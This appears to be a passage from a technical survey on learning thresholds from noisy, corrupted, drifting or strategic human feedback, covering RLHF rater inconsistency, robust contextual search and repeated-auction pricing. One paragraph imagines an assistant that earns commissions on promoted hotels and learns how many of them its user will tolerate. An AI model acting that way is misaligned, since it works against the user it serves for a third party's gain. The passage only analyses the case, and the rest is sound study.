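Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C, but people tap the wrong button 10% of the time. The better response then wins each comparison 90% of the time, including A against C. Under Bradley-Terry, each of these results implies a score gap of 2.2. The three results can't all fit, because the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two. A least-squares fit gives gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.9. The ranking is correct, but the model predicts that A beats B 81% of the time and C 95% of the time, instead of 90% for both. If the model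 were fitted only to comparisons between a good response and a catastrophic one, it would put them only about 2.2 apart, because wrong taps keep the good response from winning more than 90% of the time.

The method produces scores even when the model fits poorly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a version that returns the closest Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the model is correct. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them. Kallus also develops methods that work when the curve is unknown.

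The damage may depend on what the learner estimates. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulated comparisons in which the choice depended on each item's own score and on known features. When the noise didn't match the Bradley-Terry curve, one item's score was off by more than 0.16 on average, but the weights on the features remained unbiased. That is encouraging for learning θ, but the simulated noise was always symmetric (normal or logistic) and independent of the features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the instructions and the rater's expertise.

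### How often raters contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the user. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
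| "much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| all | 51 of 75 (68%) |

If the errors were independent random flips, an agreement rate of 68% would mean that each answer was wrong with probability 0.2, and a majority vote would need 13 repeats to be 99% reliable. Threshold noise could explain the lower agreement for slight preferences, but small variations in a threshold can't explain why a quarter of the strong preferences also changed. The sample is small, and some of these changes may not be full reversals because participants could also answer "about the same".

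*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictory ratings in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated responses from AI systems. In 20% of pairs of nearly identical exchanges, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

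Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers don't express a preference. A person may have no opinion about a routine greeting but still have to pick a number. Asking that person repeatedly can't reveal a hidden threshold, because they don't have one.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The two groups may also hold different values, which is a separate problem from noise. But if the inconsistent raters err towards leniency, collecting more answers won't correct this, because averaging cancels only errors that are equally likely in either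 direction.

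## Arbitrary wrong answers and changing values

Averaging repeated answers works only if the errors follow a statistical pattern, and many errors don't. A user in a hurry may say "fine" to everything for an afternoon, or a colleague may borrow the account for a week. Some learning algorithms can handle such errors without any assumption about when or why they happen, and their guarantees depend only on the total amount of error.

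### Measuring corruption

Suppose that in some rounds the user reacts as if the threshold were θ·x + z instead of θ·x. The shift z can be anything, and the learner never sees it. Researchers measure the total *corruption* in two ways:

- C₀ is the number of rounds in which z is not zero.
- C₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the shifts.

A shift changes the reaction only if the level lies between the true threshold and the shifted one. Other shifts are harmless, so C₀ is in effect the number of wrong answers. C₁ gives less weight to small errors. If a user's threshold is off by one millionth in each of a million rounds, C₀ is a million but C₁ is 1.

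Every learner's worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to C₀. Suppose one user has a threshold of 1/3 on every task and another has 2/3, but for the first C₀ rounds the second user answers as the first would. A deterministic learner then chooses the same levels for both users in those rounds. No level is within 0.01 of both thresholds, so the learner makes at least C₀/2 mistakes with one of the two users. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of values to show that regret under the pricing loss is at least of order C₀, even if the seller knows C₀.

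### Ulam's game

Mathematicians studied a simpler version of this problem long before contextual search. Alfréd Rényi described a similar game in 1961, and in 1976 Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers disagree, would take up to 41.

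A counting argument shows that 24 questions are too few. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. Each number can produce n + 1 of them, one without a lie and one for each question the lie could fall on. Two numbers can't share a pattern, so 1,000,000 × (n + 1) can be at most 2ⁿ. The smallest n that meets this condition is 25. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) recounts that Andrzej Pelc proved 25 questions are enough. With two lies, the same count shows that at least 29 questions are needed.

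A good questioner keeps track of two groups: the numbers that fit every answer and the numbers that fit all but one. The questioner rules out a number only when it contradicts two answers.

In 1980, Ronald Rivest and colleagues found a strategy that identifies a hidden number among n possibilities, despite C lies, in log n + C log log n + O(C log C) questions. Kalupahana and colleagues show through a closer analysis that the same strategy needs only O(C + log n). But the questioner has to know C in advance, and an assistant doesn't know how many wrong answers it will get. The game also has only one hidden number, whereas the threshold an assistant has to find changes with every task.

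### Discarding a region only after repeated contradictions

*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gave the first robust method for many features. Suppose the learner knows that at most c answers are wrong. The true θ then contradicts at most c answers, so the learner can discard any value vector that contradicts more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the remaining vectors the *protected region*.

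The geometric methods need a convex set, but the protected region may have dents or holes, so the learner looks for a flat cut with the whole protected region on one side. With two features, one of the learner's tests eventually provides such a cut, but with three features this may never happen, and the learner has to build a new cut by combining its tests.

The method takes Projected Volume and stretches each of its cuts into an *epoch* of many tests. During an epoch, the knowledge set stays the same and every test passes through the same central point. With d features, 2dc(d + 1) + 1 tests are enough to guarantee a safe cut:

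- Mark 2d points very close to the centre, one on either side of it along each axis. Every test passes through the centre, so every answer contradicts at least one of these points.
- After 2dc(d + 1) + 1 tests, at least one marked point has therefore contradicted more than c(d + 1) answers.
- Any point in the convex hull of the protected region (the region with its dents and holes filled in) is a mixture of at most d + 1 protected vectors. An answer that contradicts the mixture also contradicts at least one of these vectors, and each of them contradicts at most c answers. The mixture therefore contradicts at most c(d + 1).
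- So the marked point lies outside the convex hull, and some flat cut separates the two. The cut passes close to the centre, so it removes a substantial part of the knowledge set.

With three features and one possible wrong answer, the learner makes 25 tests for each cut. With ten possible wrong answers, it makes 241.

If the learner doesn't know how many answers are wrong, it runs several copies of the method and passes each answer to only some of them. A copy that gets one answer in 100 will probably see only about one of 100 wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − β, the number of mistakes under the ε-ball loss is

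O(d³ · log(T/β) · log(d/ε) · log(1/β) · (log T + C₀)).

This was the first bound of its kind to grow only with powers of log T, but it is very large. With three features, a million rounds, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, each wrong answer adds more than 10,000 to the bound, ignoring the hidden constant. The running time also grows faster than any polynomial in log T, because the learner must consider many combinations of answers that might be wrong.

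### The ε-window median

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider got rid of the knowledge set altogether in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*. Their learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible value vectors and never removes any of them. The weights form a *density*, evenly spread at first over all vectors of length at most 1. Each round then goes like this:

1. Work out the threshold that every value vector predicts for context x.
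2. Choose the level y for which the predictions of y + ε/2 or more have the same total weight as the predictions of y − ε/2 or less. This level is the *ε-window median*.
3. If the user says "fine", multiply the weight of every vector that predicts y + ε/2 or more by 3/2, and the weight of every vector that predicts y − ε/2 or less by 1/2. If the user says "too much", swap the two factors.
4. Leave the weight of vectors inside the window unchanged.

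The two outer groups start each round with equal weight. One gains half of that weight and the other loses half, so the total stays at 1.

This resembles the reweighting that Liu and colleagues use for random flips, but the learner doesn't need to know an error rate. The window is needed for levels that are almost right. If a cut passed through the region right around θ, a truthful answer would raise the weight of some vectors there but lower the weight of others, and could reduce their total weight.

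The previous section described a user with a threshold of 0.7 who wrongly says "too much" to a level of 0.5. A learner that made permanent cuts got stuck just below 0.5. The table shows what the density method does on the same task, with a window so narrow that we can ignore it.

| Level | Answer | Weight above 0.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 50% |
| 0.500 | "too much" (wrong) | 25% |
| 0.333 | "fine" | 38% |
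| 0.444 | "fine" | 56% |
| 0.556 | "fine" | 78% |
| 0.704 | "too much" | 67% |

After three truthful answers, the learner tries 0.704, and the wrong answer no longer limits the levels it tries. It hasn't settled yet, and its next three levels are 0.605, 0.671 and 0.737.

### Why each wrong answer permits 1.7 more mistakes

The potential in the proof is the total weight of the value vectors within ε/2 of θ. There are three cases:

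- If the answer is wrong, the potential falls by at most half, because no weight ever falls by more than that.
- If the answer is truthful and the level misses the threshold by more than ε, all these vectors are outside the window on the side that gains. The potential grows by a factor of 3/2.
- If the answer is truthful and the level is within ε of the threshold, the potential doesn't fall. Some of these vectors may be on the wrong side of the level, but by no more than ε/2, so they are inside the window.

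The potential starts at (ε/4)^d or more, because even when θ has length 1, the vectors near it include a ball of radius ε/4. It can never exceed 1. If L is the number of mistakes in rounds with truthful answers, then

(ε/4)^d × (1/2)^C₀ × (3/2)^L ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ (ln 2/ln 1.5) × C₀ + d ln(4/ε)/ln 1.5 ≈ 1.71 C₀ + 2.47 d ln(4/ε).

Each wrong answer can halve the potential, which takes about 1.71 increases of 50% to undo. Each wrong answer therefore allows about 1.7 further mistakes, besides the one the learner may make in that round. The total number of mistakes is O(C₀ + d log(1/ε)), and no algorithm can have a better growth rate.

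Ten wrong answers thus add at most 27 mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and no wrong answers, the formula gives limits of 44 mistakes for three features and 1,477 for 100. The limits for Projected Volume were about 370 and 22,000, so the robust method has the better guarantee even when no answers are wrong.

The factors of 3/2 and 1/2 are a compromise, because a learner that adjusts less after each answer is misled less by wrong answers but learns more slowly from truthful ones. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, each wrong answer would allow only 1.1 further mistakes, but the limit on mistakes with three features and truthful answers would rise from 44 to 189.

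### A faster version

The ε-window median takes a lot of computation. Every test divides the value vectors along flat boundaries, and the learner needs a separate weight for each resulting region. With d features and T rounds, the number of regions can grow like T^d, which is about 10¹⁸ for three features and a million rounds.

For the symmetric loss, Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider therefore also give a version that changes the weights smoothly. The learner computes the average of all value vectors, weighted by the density, and chooses the threshold that this average predicts. After a "fine", it multiplies each vector's weight by 1 + (p − y)/3, where p is the threshold the vector predicts and y is the level. After a "too much", the factor is 1 − (p − y)/3.

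If the level is 0.5 and the user says "fine", the density rises by 10% at a vector that predicts 0.8, falls by 10% at one that predicts 0.2, and rises by 0.3% at one that predicts 0.51. The density therefore changes little at vectors whose predictions are close to the level. It also stays *log-concave*, which means that its logarithm never curves upward, so known algorithms can approximate its average in polynomial time.

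The total loss is O(C₁ + d log T), so it depends on the size of the errors, not their number. Suppose the level misses the threshold by ℓ. A truthful answer then multiplies the weight near θ by about 1 + ℓ/3. The shift z must be at least ℓ to flip the answer, and the flip multiplies that weight by about 1 − ℓ/3. An error that causes little damage therefore adds little to C₁.

Even when every answer is truthful, the bound contains log T, whereas Cosson and colleagues' bound of 12√d doesn't. Sakaue's theorem, which the previous section applied to random flips, might remove the log T. It bounds the total loss in terms of the loss in the flipped rounds, which is at most C₁. If the theorem also holds when an adversary picks the flips, the total loss would be O(C₁ + √d).

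Gradient descent is much simpler. The learner keeps one estimate of θ and moves it a small step along x after a "fine" and a small step back after a "too much". Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a bound of O(√T + C₀) for it under the symmetric loss. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

All these results assume a linear threshold. Zuo (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search*, assumes only that similar contexts have similar thresholds, and lets the adversary flip an answer after seeing the level. With one feature, the total symmetric loss is O(C₀ log T). With three features, the bound contains a term of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds, even if every answer is truthful. Dropping the linear assumption can therefore increase the bound more than a fair number of wrong answers would.

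### Wrong answers under the pricing loss

The density method is not safe under the pricing loss. Once it has nearly found the threshold, it keeps choosing levels just above and just below it, and each level above the threshold loses the full value of that round.

In *Robust Contextual Pricing*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2025) run C₀ + 1 copies of Liu and colleagues' algorithm and always choose the highest level that any copy proposes. A refusal updates only the copy that proposed the level, and an acceptance updates one copy chosen at random. Each wrong answer therefore reaches only one copy, so at least one copy receives none. The regret is of order (C₀ + 1) · d log log T.

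They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can reach O(C₀ + d log log T). With a single feature and about log log T wrong answers, such an algorithm's regret must be at least of order C₀²/log C₀. The cautious search for one feature has very low regret because refusals are rare, and a few false refusals are enough to remove this advantage.

Kalupahana and colleagues add safety checks to ordinary binary search for a single feature. Before each midpoint, the learner tests both ends of the current interval. If the user refuses the lower end or accepts the upper end, some answer must have been wrong, and the learner goes back to the previous, larger interval. Each step with truthful answers brings the search one step closer to the right final interval, and a step with a wrong answer takes it at most one step further away. With ten wrong answers and a million rounds, the search takes about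 40 steps instead of 20, not counting final checks on the interval it reaches.

When there are many features, Castiglioni and Stradi combine the density method with separate sets of earlier tests, each enough to predict the current threshold. If at most B of these sets contain bad data, the learner keeps 2B + 1 of them, computes a cautious estimate from each, and chooses the (B + 1)-th largest. At least B + 1 of the sets are sound, so the chosen estimate can't be too high or far too low.

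The table leaves out constants, and the first row assumes that C₀ is at least 1.

| Method | Features | Regret if C₀ is known | Regret if C₀ is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| parallel copies | any number | C₀ · d log log T | (C₀ + log T) · d log log T |
| safety checks | one | C₀ + log T | C₀ + log² T |
| separate sets of tests | any number | C₀d + d² log T | C₀d + d² log T + d log² T |

The extra log² T arises because an assistant that doesn't know C₀ can never be sure that wrong answers haven't left its level too low, so it must occasionally try a slightly higher one. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that a learner can't avoid this term if its regret is to grow only in proportion to C₀ with high probability.

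### When values drift

An answer can also become wrong long after the user gives it. Suppose the threshold for some task is 0.55 in January and the user truthfully says "fine" to 0.5. By June the threshold has fallen to 0.4. The January answer now rules out the user's current values, and a learner that still relies on it will keep exceeding the new threshold.

*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021) gives two reasons for such drift in advertising. An advertiser's bids depend on how much of the day's budget is left, and some buyers are still learning what a product is worth to them. An assistant's user may likewise become more trusting with experience, or the assistant's behaviour may change what the user wants.

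In 2026, Feng and Rezaeimoghadam published nearly optimal results for this problem under the pricing loss. They let the value vector θ change from round to round. The *variation budget* V is an upper bound on the total length of these changes, and the learner knows V in advance. They compare the learner with one that knows the current θ in every round.

If every task has the same context, the algorithm works like this:

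1. Do a binary search until the interval is no longer than δ, which is √(V/T) or 1/T, whichever is larger.
2. Choose a level δ below the lower end of the interval, and keep choosing it.
3. If the user refuses this level, start again from scratch.
4. Start again in any case after about √(T/V) rounds.

The assistant needs both kinds of restart. If the threshold falls, the user refuses the usual level and the assistant notices at once. But if the threshold rises, the user keeps saying "fine", so without a scheduled restart the assistant could stay too timid permanently.

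The margin in step 2 keeps the slightest fall in the threshold from causing a refusal and a needless restart. A refusal then means that the threshold has moved by at least δ since the search began, which can happen at most V/δ times, or about √(TV) times for the chosen δ. The scheduled restarts, the margin and the unnoticed rises also contribute terms of order √(TV), and each search takes at most about log T rounds. The total regret is therefore O((√(TV) + 1) log T). Every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order √(TV) + log log T in some cases.

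### Why different tasks need several margins

When contexts change, small changes in the user's values can badly mislead the learner. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam give an example that we can apply to the travel assistant. Suppose the weight on urgency is always 0.5, and the weight on reversibility goes from 0.26 to 0.23 and back. The assistant allows a margin of 0.01 whenever it makes a cut.

The first task involves only reversibility. The user accepts a level of 0.26, and the assistant concludes that the weight on reversibility is at least 0.25. The second task is almost the same but very slightly urgent, with x close to (0.01, 1). The user refuses a level of about 0.24. Allowing for the margin, the assistant concludes that 0.01 times the weight on urgency, plus the weight on reversibility, is at most 0.2501.

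Together, these conclusions imply that the weight on urgency is at most 0.01. A change of 0.03 in one weight has caused an error of 0.49 in the other, because the two tasks were so similar that the assistant's estimate depended on a tiny difference between the answers. On a purely urgent task, its knowledge set has a width of only 0.01, so it seems to know the threshold almost exactly. If it chooses the lowest level, 0, the user says "fine" every time and the assistant never learns that 0.5 would have been acceptable.

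Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's algorithm therefore keeps several knowledge sets, with margins of δ, 2δ, 4δ and so on. It runs a test whenever the ellipsoid of any set that isn't yet empty is too wide for that set's margin. Otherwise, it acts on the nonempty set with the smallest margin. In the example, the set with a margin of 0.04 still contains the true weights. Its width on the urgent task is at least 0.5, so the assistant runs a test instead of staying at 0.

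The regret is O((d² + d^(3/2)·√(TV)) log² T). For a fixed number of features d, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With a single margin, tuned for the best bound the analysis allows, the regret can grow like V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000 rounds and V = 1, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √(TV).

### Three users

Suppose an assistant gets 20 reactions a day for a year, all to the same task, so T is 7,300. One user has a threshold of 0.7 but taps at random on Fridays. A second user's threshold drops once, from 0.7 to 0.3, halfway through the year. A third user's threshold drifts steadily from 0.7 to 0.6. The table gives C₀ and C₁ relative to whichever fixed threshold makes them smallest.

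| User | C₀ | C₁ | V | √(TV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careless on Fridays | about 520 | up to 520 | up to 1,040 | up to 2,800 |
| changes once | up to 3,650 | 1,460 | 0.4 | 54 |
| drifts slowly | up to 7,300 | about 180 | 0.1 | 27 |

The Friday user's errors are best counted as corruption. With ε = 0.01, the density method makes at most about 1,420 mistakes in the year, or one in five tasks. This share doesn't improve in later years, because the wrong answers keep coming. If the assistant knew about the habit, it could ignore Friday's answers. If the user were really more relaxed on Fridays, the answers wouldn't be wrong, and the assistant could treat "today is Friday" as another feature, which would add only about 15 to the limit on mistakes.

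For the user who changes their mind, C₀ is a poor measure because it counts the same change thousands of times. The density method would also adapt slowly. If about half the answers in the first six months were "fine", each pair of one refusal and one "fine" multiplied the weight of all thresholds below 0.3 by 3/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. After 3,650 answers, this weight is so small that it takes about 1,300 refusals, or two months of answers, to bring the level down to 0.3.

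With V = 0.4, Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's algorithm would restart at the first refusal. If the threshold had risen from 0.3 to 0.7 instead, the assistant would detect the change at the next scheduled restart, at most 136 tasks, or about a week, later. But it would repeat its search every week for the rest of the year, although the user changed only once. Putting numbers into the proof gives an upper limit of about 1,130 on total regret, almost a third of what an assistant that never took a step would lose.

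Slow drift causes less trouble. With V = 0.1, the assistant restarts about every two weeks, and the threshold moves by only about 0.004 between restarts, roughly the size of the margin.

An assistant doesn't know which of these users it has. If someone who has accepted the same step for months suddenly says "too much", a method for wrong answers will hardly change its level, while a method for changing values will discard everything it has learned. The guarantee for drift also assumes that every answer is truthful when the user gives it. With the Friday user, a single careless tap could trigger a restart, and another during the new search could leave the assistant with the wrong level until the next restart.

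## When a person answers strategically

A repeat buyer may have a good reason to answer falsely, unlike someone who taps the wrong button. If refusals today lead to lower prices tomorrow, the buyer can gain by refusing an offer worth accepting.

So far, the travel assistant's user has had no reason to answer falsely. They want steps close to their threshold, and a false "too much" would only make the assistant too timid. They would have a reason if the assistant were learning the level of something they merely put up with. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on promoted hotels and is learning how many of them the user will tolerate. The user would rather see none, so they might complain long before reaching their limit. Buyers always have this kind of reason, because they would rather pay less than the most they would accept.

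### What a false refusal is worth

Suppose a buyer's value is 0.8 in every round and the buyer knows that the seller uses binary search. The buyer's *surplus* in a round is the value minus the price if they buy, and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 measures the buyer's patience. Surplus in the next round counts γ times as much as surplus now.

An honest buyer accepts the first two prices, 0.5 and 0.75, for surpluses of 0.3 and 0.05. After that they gain almost nothing, because the prices close in on 0.8. A buyer who refuses the first price keeps every later price below 0.5. The seller next offers 0.25, then 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the buyer accepts them all. The lie costs 0.3 once and then brings in more than 0.3 in every round. The total discounted surplus is

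- about 0.3 + 0.05γ for the honest buyer
- 0.3γ/(1 − γ) + 0.25γ/(1 − γ/2) for the buyer who lies once.

Lying and honesty earn the buyer the same amount when γ is about 0.40, so any buyer more patient than that does better by lying. A smaller lie, accepting 0.5 and then refusing 0.75, gives up only 0.05 and beats honesty once γ is above about 0.24.

Buyers who are more patient gain by refusing several times at the start. The table shows the best number of initial refusals and how those refusals affect a seller who has a million rounds.

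| γ | Surplus if honest | Best number of false refusals | Surplus with them | Later prices stay below | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 300,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 3 | 5.00 | 0.125 | 675,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 6 | 73.9 | 0.016 | 784,000 |

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) calls binary search "too aggressive" for this reason. The cautious search, which does so well against truthful buyers, is even easier to exploit this way, because a learner that draws conclusions faster from refusals can be misled with fewer lies. If the buyer keeps refusing, its first three prices are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, so three false refusals keep every later price below 1/16, compared with 1/8 for binary search.

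### Why ordinary regret misses the problem

Many learning algorithms are judged by comparing the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned, given the answers the buyer actually gave. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows that this comparison is almost useless against a strategic buyer. Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 acts throughout as if it were 0.1. The best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1, which would have earned 100,000 over a million rounds. The cautious search earns about 1.2 less, so its ordinary regret is tiny. But a seller who charged just under 0.8 in every round, regardless of the buyer's answers, would have earned almost 800,000.

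Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret* as the revenue the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer, minus the revenue the seller earns from a strategic one. The seller announces an algorithm, and the buyer responds with whatever strategy maximises their discounted surplus. If the value is always v, strategic regret is Tv minus the seller's revenue, or about 700,000 in this example. If the value varies randomly from round to round, T·p·Pr(value ≥ p) replaces Tv, where p is the price that maximises this product.

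The benchmark assumes that buyers answer honestly, which is reasonable because a buyer can't influence a fixed price and so has no reason to lie.

### Monotone and Phased

Amin and colleagues propose two algorithms that make lying less attractive. The first, called Monotone, is for a buyer with a fixed value:

1. Start with a price of 1.
2. After each refusal, multiply the price by β, a number slightly below 1.
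3. After an acceptance, keep the price the same.

The seller sets β to √T/(1 + √T), which is about 0.999 for a million rounds. Each refusal then lowers the price by only 0.1%, so the buyer has to give up many purchases to get a low price.

A buyer who refuses once more at price p loses a surplus of v − p but lowers every later price by (1 − β)p. Those later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), so the buyer starts accepting once v − p is at least (1 − β)p·γ/(1 − γ). With v = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the buyer starts accepting at a price of about 0.79, after nine more refusals than an honest buyer would make. That price falls to 0.73 with γ = 0.99 and to 0.40 with γ = 0.999.

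The regret bound is O(T_γ·√T), where T_γ is the buyer's *effective horizon*, the sum of the discount weights over all rounds. For a long interaction, T_γ is about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A buyer with a short horizon has little reason to give up many purchases for the sake of later ones.

Lowering the price in small steps can lose many sales, because even an honest buyer refuses until the price falls to their value. Larger steps lose fewer sales, but the seller may settle on a price that is much too low. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that every algorithm that only lowers its price until the first acceptance has regret of at least about √T/4 over T rounds against some truthful buyer. That is 250 for a million rounds, whereas the cautious search loses only a few units.

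The second algorithm, Phased, is for a buyer whose value varies randomly from round to round. The seller chooses from a finite list of prices and works in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. In a phase of length n, the seller first offers each price about n^α times, with α between 0 and 1. For the rest of the phase, the seller charges whichever price earned the most in these trials. The buyer can't gain by lying after the trials, because those answers don't affect any later price. Lying during the trials can benefit the buyer. Running more trials improves the seller's estimates and also discourages lying, because a buyer who lies loses more surplus before the lower price arrives.

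The regret of Phased is of order T^α + T_γ^(1/α), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and T_γ = 1,000, the best α makes this about 35,000, while Monotone's bound is of order a million, which guarantees nothing. But the constants for Phased grow quickly when two prices earn almost the same revenue. The proof also assumes that the chance of a sale changes gradually with the price, which rules out the fixed value that Monotone handles. Without this assumption, the choice between two nearby prices could matter little to the buyer but greatly change the seller's revenue.

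### Why learning cannot pay against a fully patient buyer

If the buyer doesn't discount at all, T_γ equals T, and Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has strategic regret proportional to T. Their proof turns any pricing algorithm into a one-off sale in which the buyer reports a value. The main idea also works directly with two possible buyers, whose values are 0.5 and 1:

- Suppose the seller loses at most r per round on average against the buyer with value 0.5. That buyer never pays more than 0.5 per purchase on average, so they must buy in at least a fraction 1 − 2r of the rounds.
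- The buyer with value 1 can copy every answer. They would then gain at least 0.5 on each purchase on average, for a surplus of at least 0.5 − r per round.
- Their best strategy earns at least as much as copying. Whatever surplus the buyer keeps, the seller can't have, so the seller loses at least 0.5 − r per round against them.

Either r or 0.5 − r is always at least 0.25, so the seller loses at least 250,000 in a million rounds against one of the two buyers. For buyers who do discount, Amin and colleagues prove that regret is at least T_γ/12 for some value.

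The seller can still estimate the buyer's value accurately by making every price random and letting no answer affect a later price, since the buyer then has no reason to lie. But the seller can't use this estimate to charge more, because a buyer who expected that would answer differently.

All the positive results therefore need a seller who is more patient than the buyer. Amin and colleagues consider this realistic in online advertising, where an advertiser often wants to reach people who have just visited its website, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. But γ applies to each round, so more frequent rounds make a buyer more patient from one round to the next. An advertiser who buys 5,000 advertising slots a day and cares half as much about tomorrow as about today has an effective horizon of about 7,200 rounds. Someone who reacts to an assistant 20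 times a day and cares half as much about next month as about now has a horizon of about 870 rounds. For Monotone, that is almost as bad as the case with γ = 0.999, where the price fell to half the buyer's value.

### Penalty rounds

Mohri and Muñoz Medina keep the cautious search but punish refusals by having the seller repeat a refused price until the buyer has refused it r times before lowering it. A truthful buyer loses nothing, since the price was too high anyway, but a buyer who lies has to give up r purchases before the price falls.

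With r = 59 and γ = 0.95, all the rounds after the penalty together count for less to the buyer than the first round they gave up. With γ = 0.75, r = 5 is enough. The buyer may still lie when a price is only just below their value, because they then give up very little by refusing. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that these are the only lies left, since the gap between the buyer's value and any price they falsely refuse is at most a quantity that shrinks like γ^r.

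Longer penalties also increase the loss from honest refusals, because each refusal now lasts r rounds. With the best choice of r, the regret is O(T_γ · log T · log log T) for γ above 1/2.

This choice depends on the horizon T. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, shows that a seller who doesn't know T can have regret proportional to T even with penalty rounds, if refusals permanently rule out higher prices. For example, suppose the buyer's value is 0.501 and the seller starts a binary search at 0.5. Refusing costs the buyer only 0.001, and the next price is 0.25, so the buyer gains by lying even when γ is 0.2. Prices then stay below 0.5, and the seller loses at least 0.001 in every later round. If the penalty has a fixed length, the buyer can still gain by lying when the value is even closer to 0.5. A seller who knows T can make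 the penalty long enough to keep the total loss small.

Drutsa's algorithm PRRFES avoids this problem by later trying prices above those the buyer has refused, so a lie doesn't limit the price permanently. Its regret is Θ(log log T) for any fixed γ below 1, the same growth rate as against a truthful buyer. Drutsa also gives a version that starts at 0 and never lowers its price, so a refusal can only delay an increase.

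The table compares the methods for a buyer with value 0.8 over a million rounds. The Monotone column shows the actual loss, and the last two columns show values calculated from the proven bounds.

| γ | Effective horizon | Monotone | Cautious search with penalties, at most | PRRFES, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7,900 | 610 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 72,500 | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 64,000 | 38,000 |

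The buyer's patience, γ, affects PRRFES's bound far more than the number of rounds does. The bound rises by only about 16% if the horizon grows from a million rounds to a trillion, but about 16-fold if γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Both penalty methods also need an upper limit on γ to set the length of the penalty, and a seller may find it hard to know how patient a buyer is.

### Products with features

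Repeating a refused price works when every round offers the same item. If the next product has different features, the seller can't ask the same question again.

In 2014, Amin and colleagues avoided repetition by separating learning from earning. Their algorithm, LEAP, described in the first section, learns only during an opening phase of random prices. A lie in this phase costs the buyer surplus immediately but can lower prices only after the phase ends. Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 and γ = 0.99 considers a lie that costs 0.1. Even if every later product were free, the total gain would be worth at most 80 when the phase ends. After discounting, the lie can be profitable only in the last 665 rounds of the phase, however long it is.

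Since the prices are random, few fall so close to the buyer's value that lying costs almost nothing. Amin and colleagues use this to prove that the number of lies grows only logarithmically with the length of the phase. With 99% probability, a buyer with γ = 0.9 tells at most about 180 lies in a phase of 10,000 rounds. The seller then has the problem from the previous section, a limited number of wrong answers at unknown times. The proof shows that these answers add little to the error in θ. For a fixed γ, the regret is O(T^(2/3)) up to logarithmic factors if the contexts are random and vary in every direction.

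*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) studies auctions with several bidders, in which the seller sets a minimum price for each one. Its algorithm, CORP, keeps learning throughout but delays using what it learns. It divides time into episodes that double in length and updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, using the results of the previous one. A bidder's lie therefore can't affect their minimum price until the next episode.

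CORP also makes the seller harder to manipulate by learning only from who won each auction and ignoring the size of the bids. A bidder who values a slot at 0.8 and bids 0.6 changes nothing if 0.6 still wins, or if 0.8 would have lost anyway. A false bid can influence later prices only if it changes the outcome, and then the bidder either loses a slot they wanted or wins one at too high a price.

If the seller knows the distribution of the random noise in the bidders' values, CORP's regret is of order log² T when the other quantities are fixed. The part of the bound that comes from strategic behaviour is proportional to log² T/log²(1/γ). For a million rounds, this ratio is about 17,000 when γ = 0.9 and 1.9 million when γ = 0.99, before multiplying by the numbers of bidders and features. The guarantee therefore takes many more rounds to become useful when bidders are patient.

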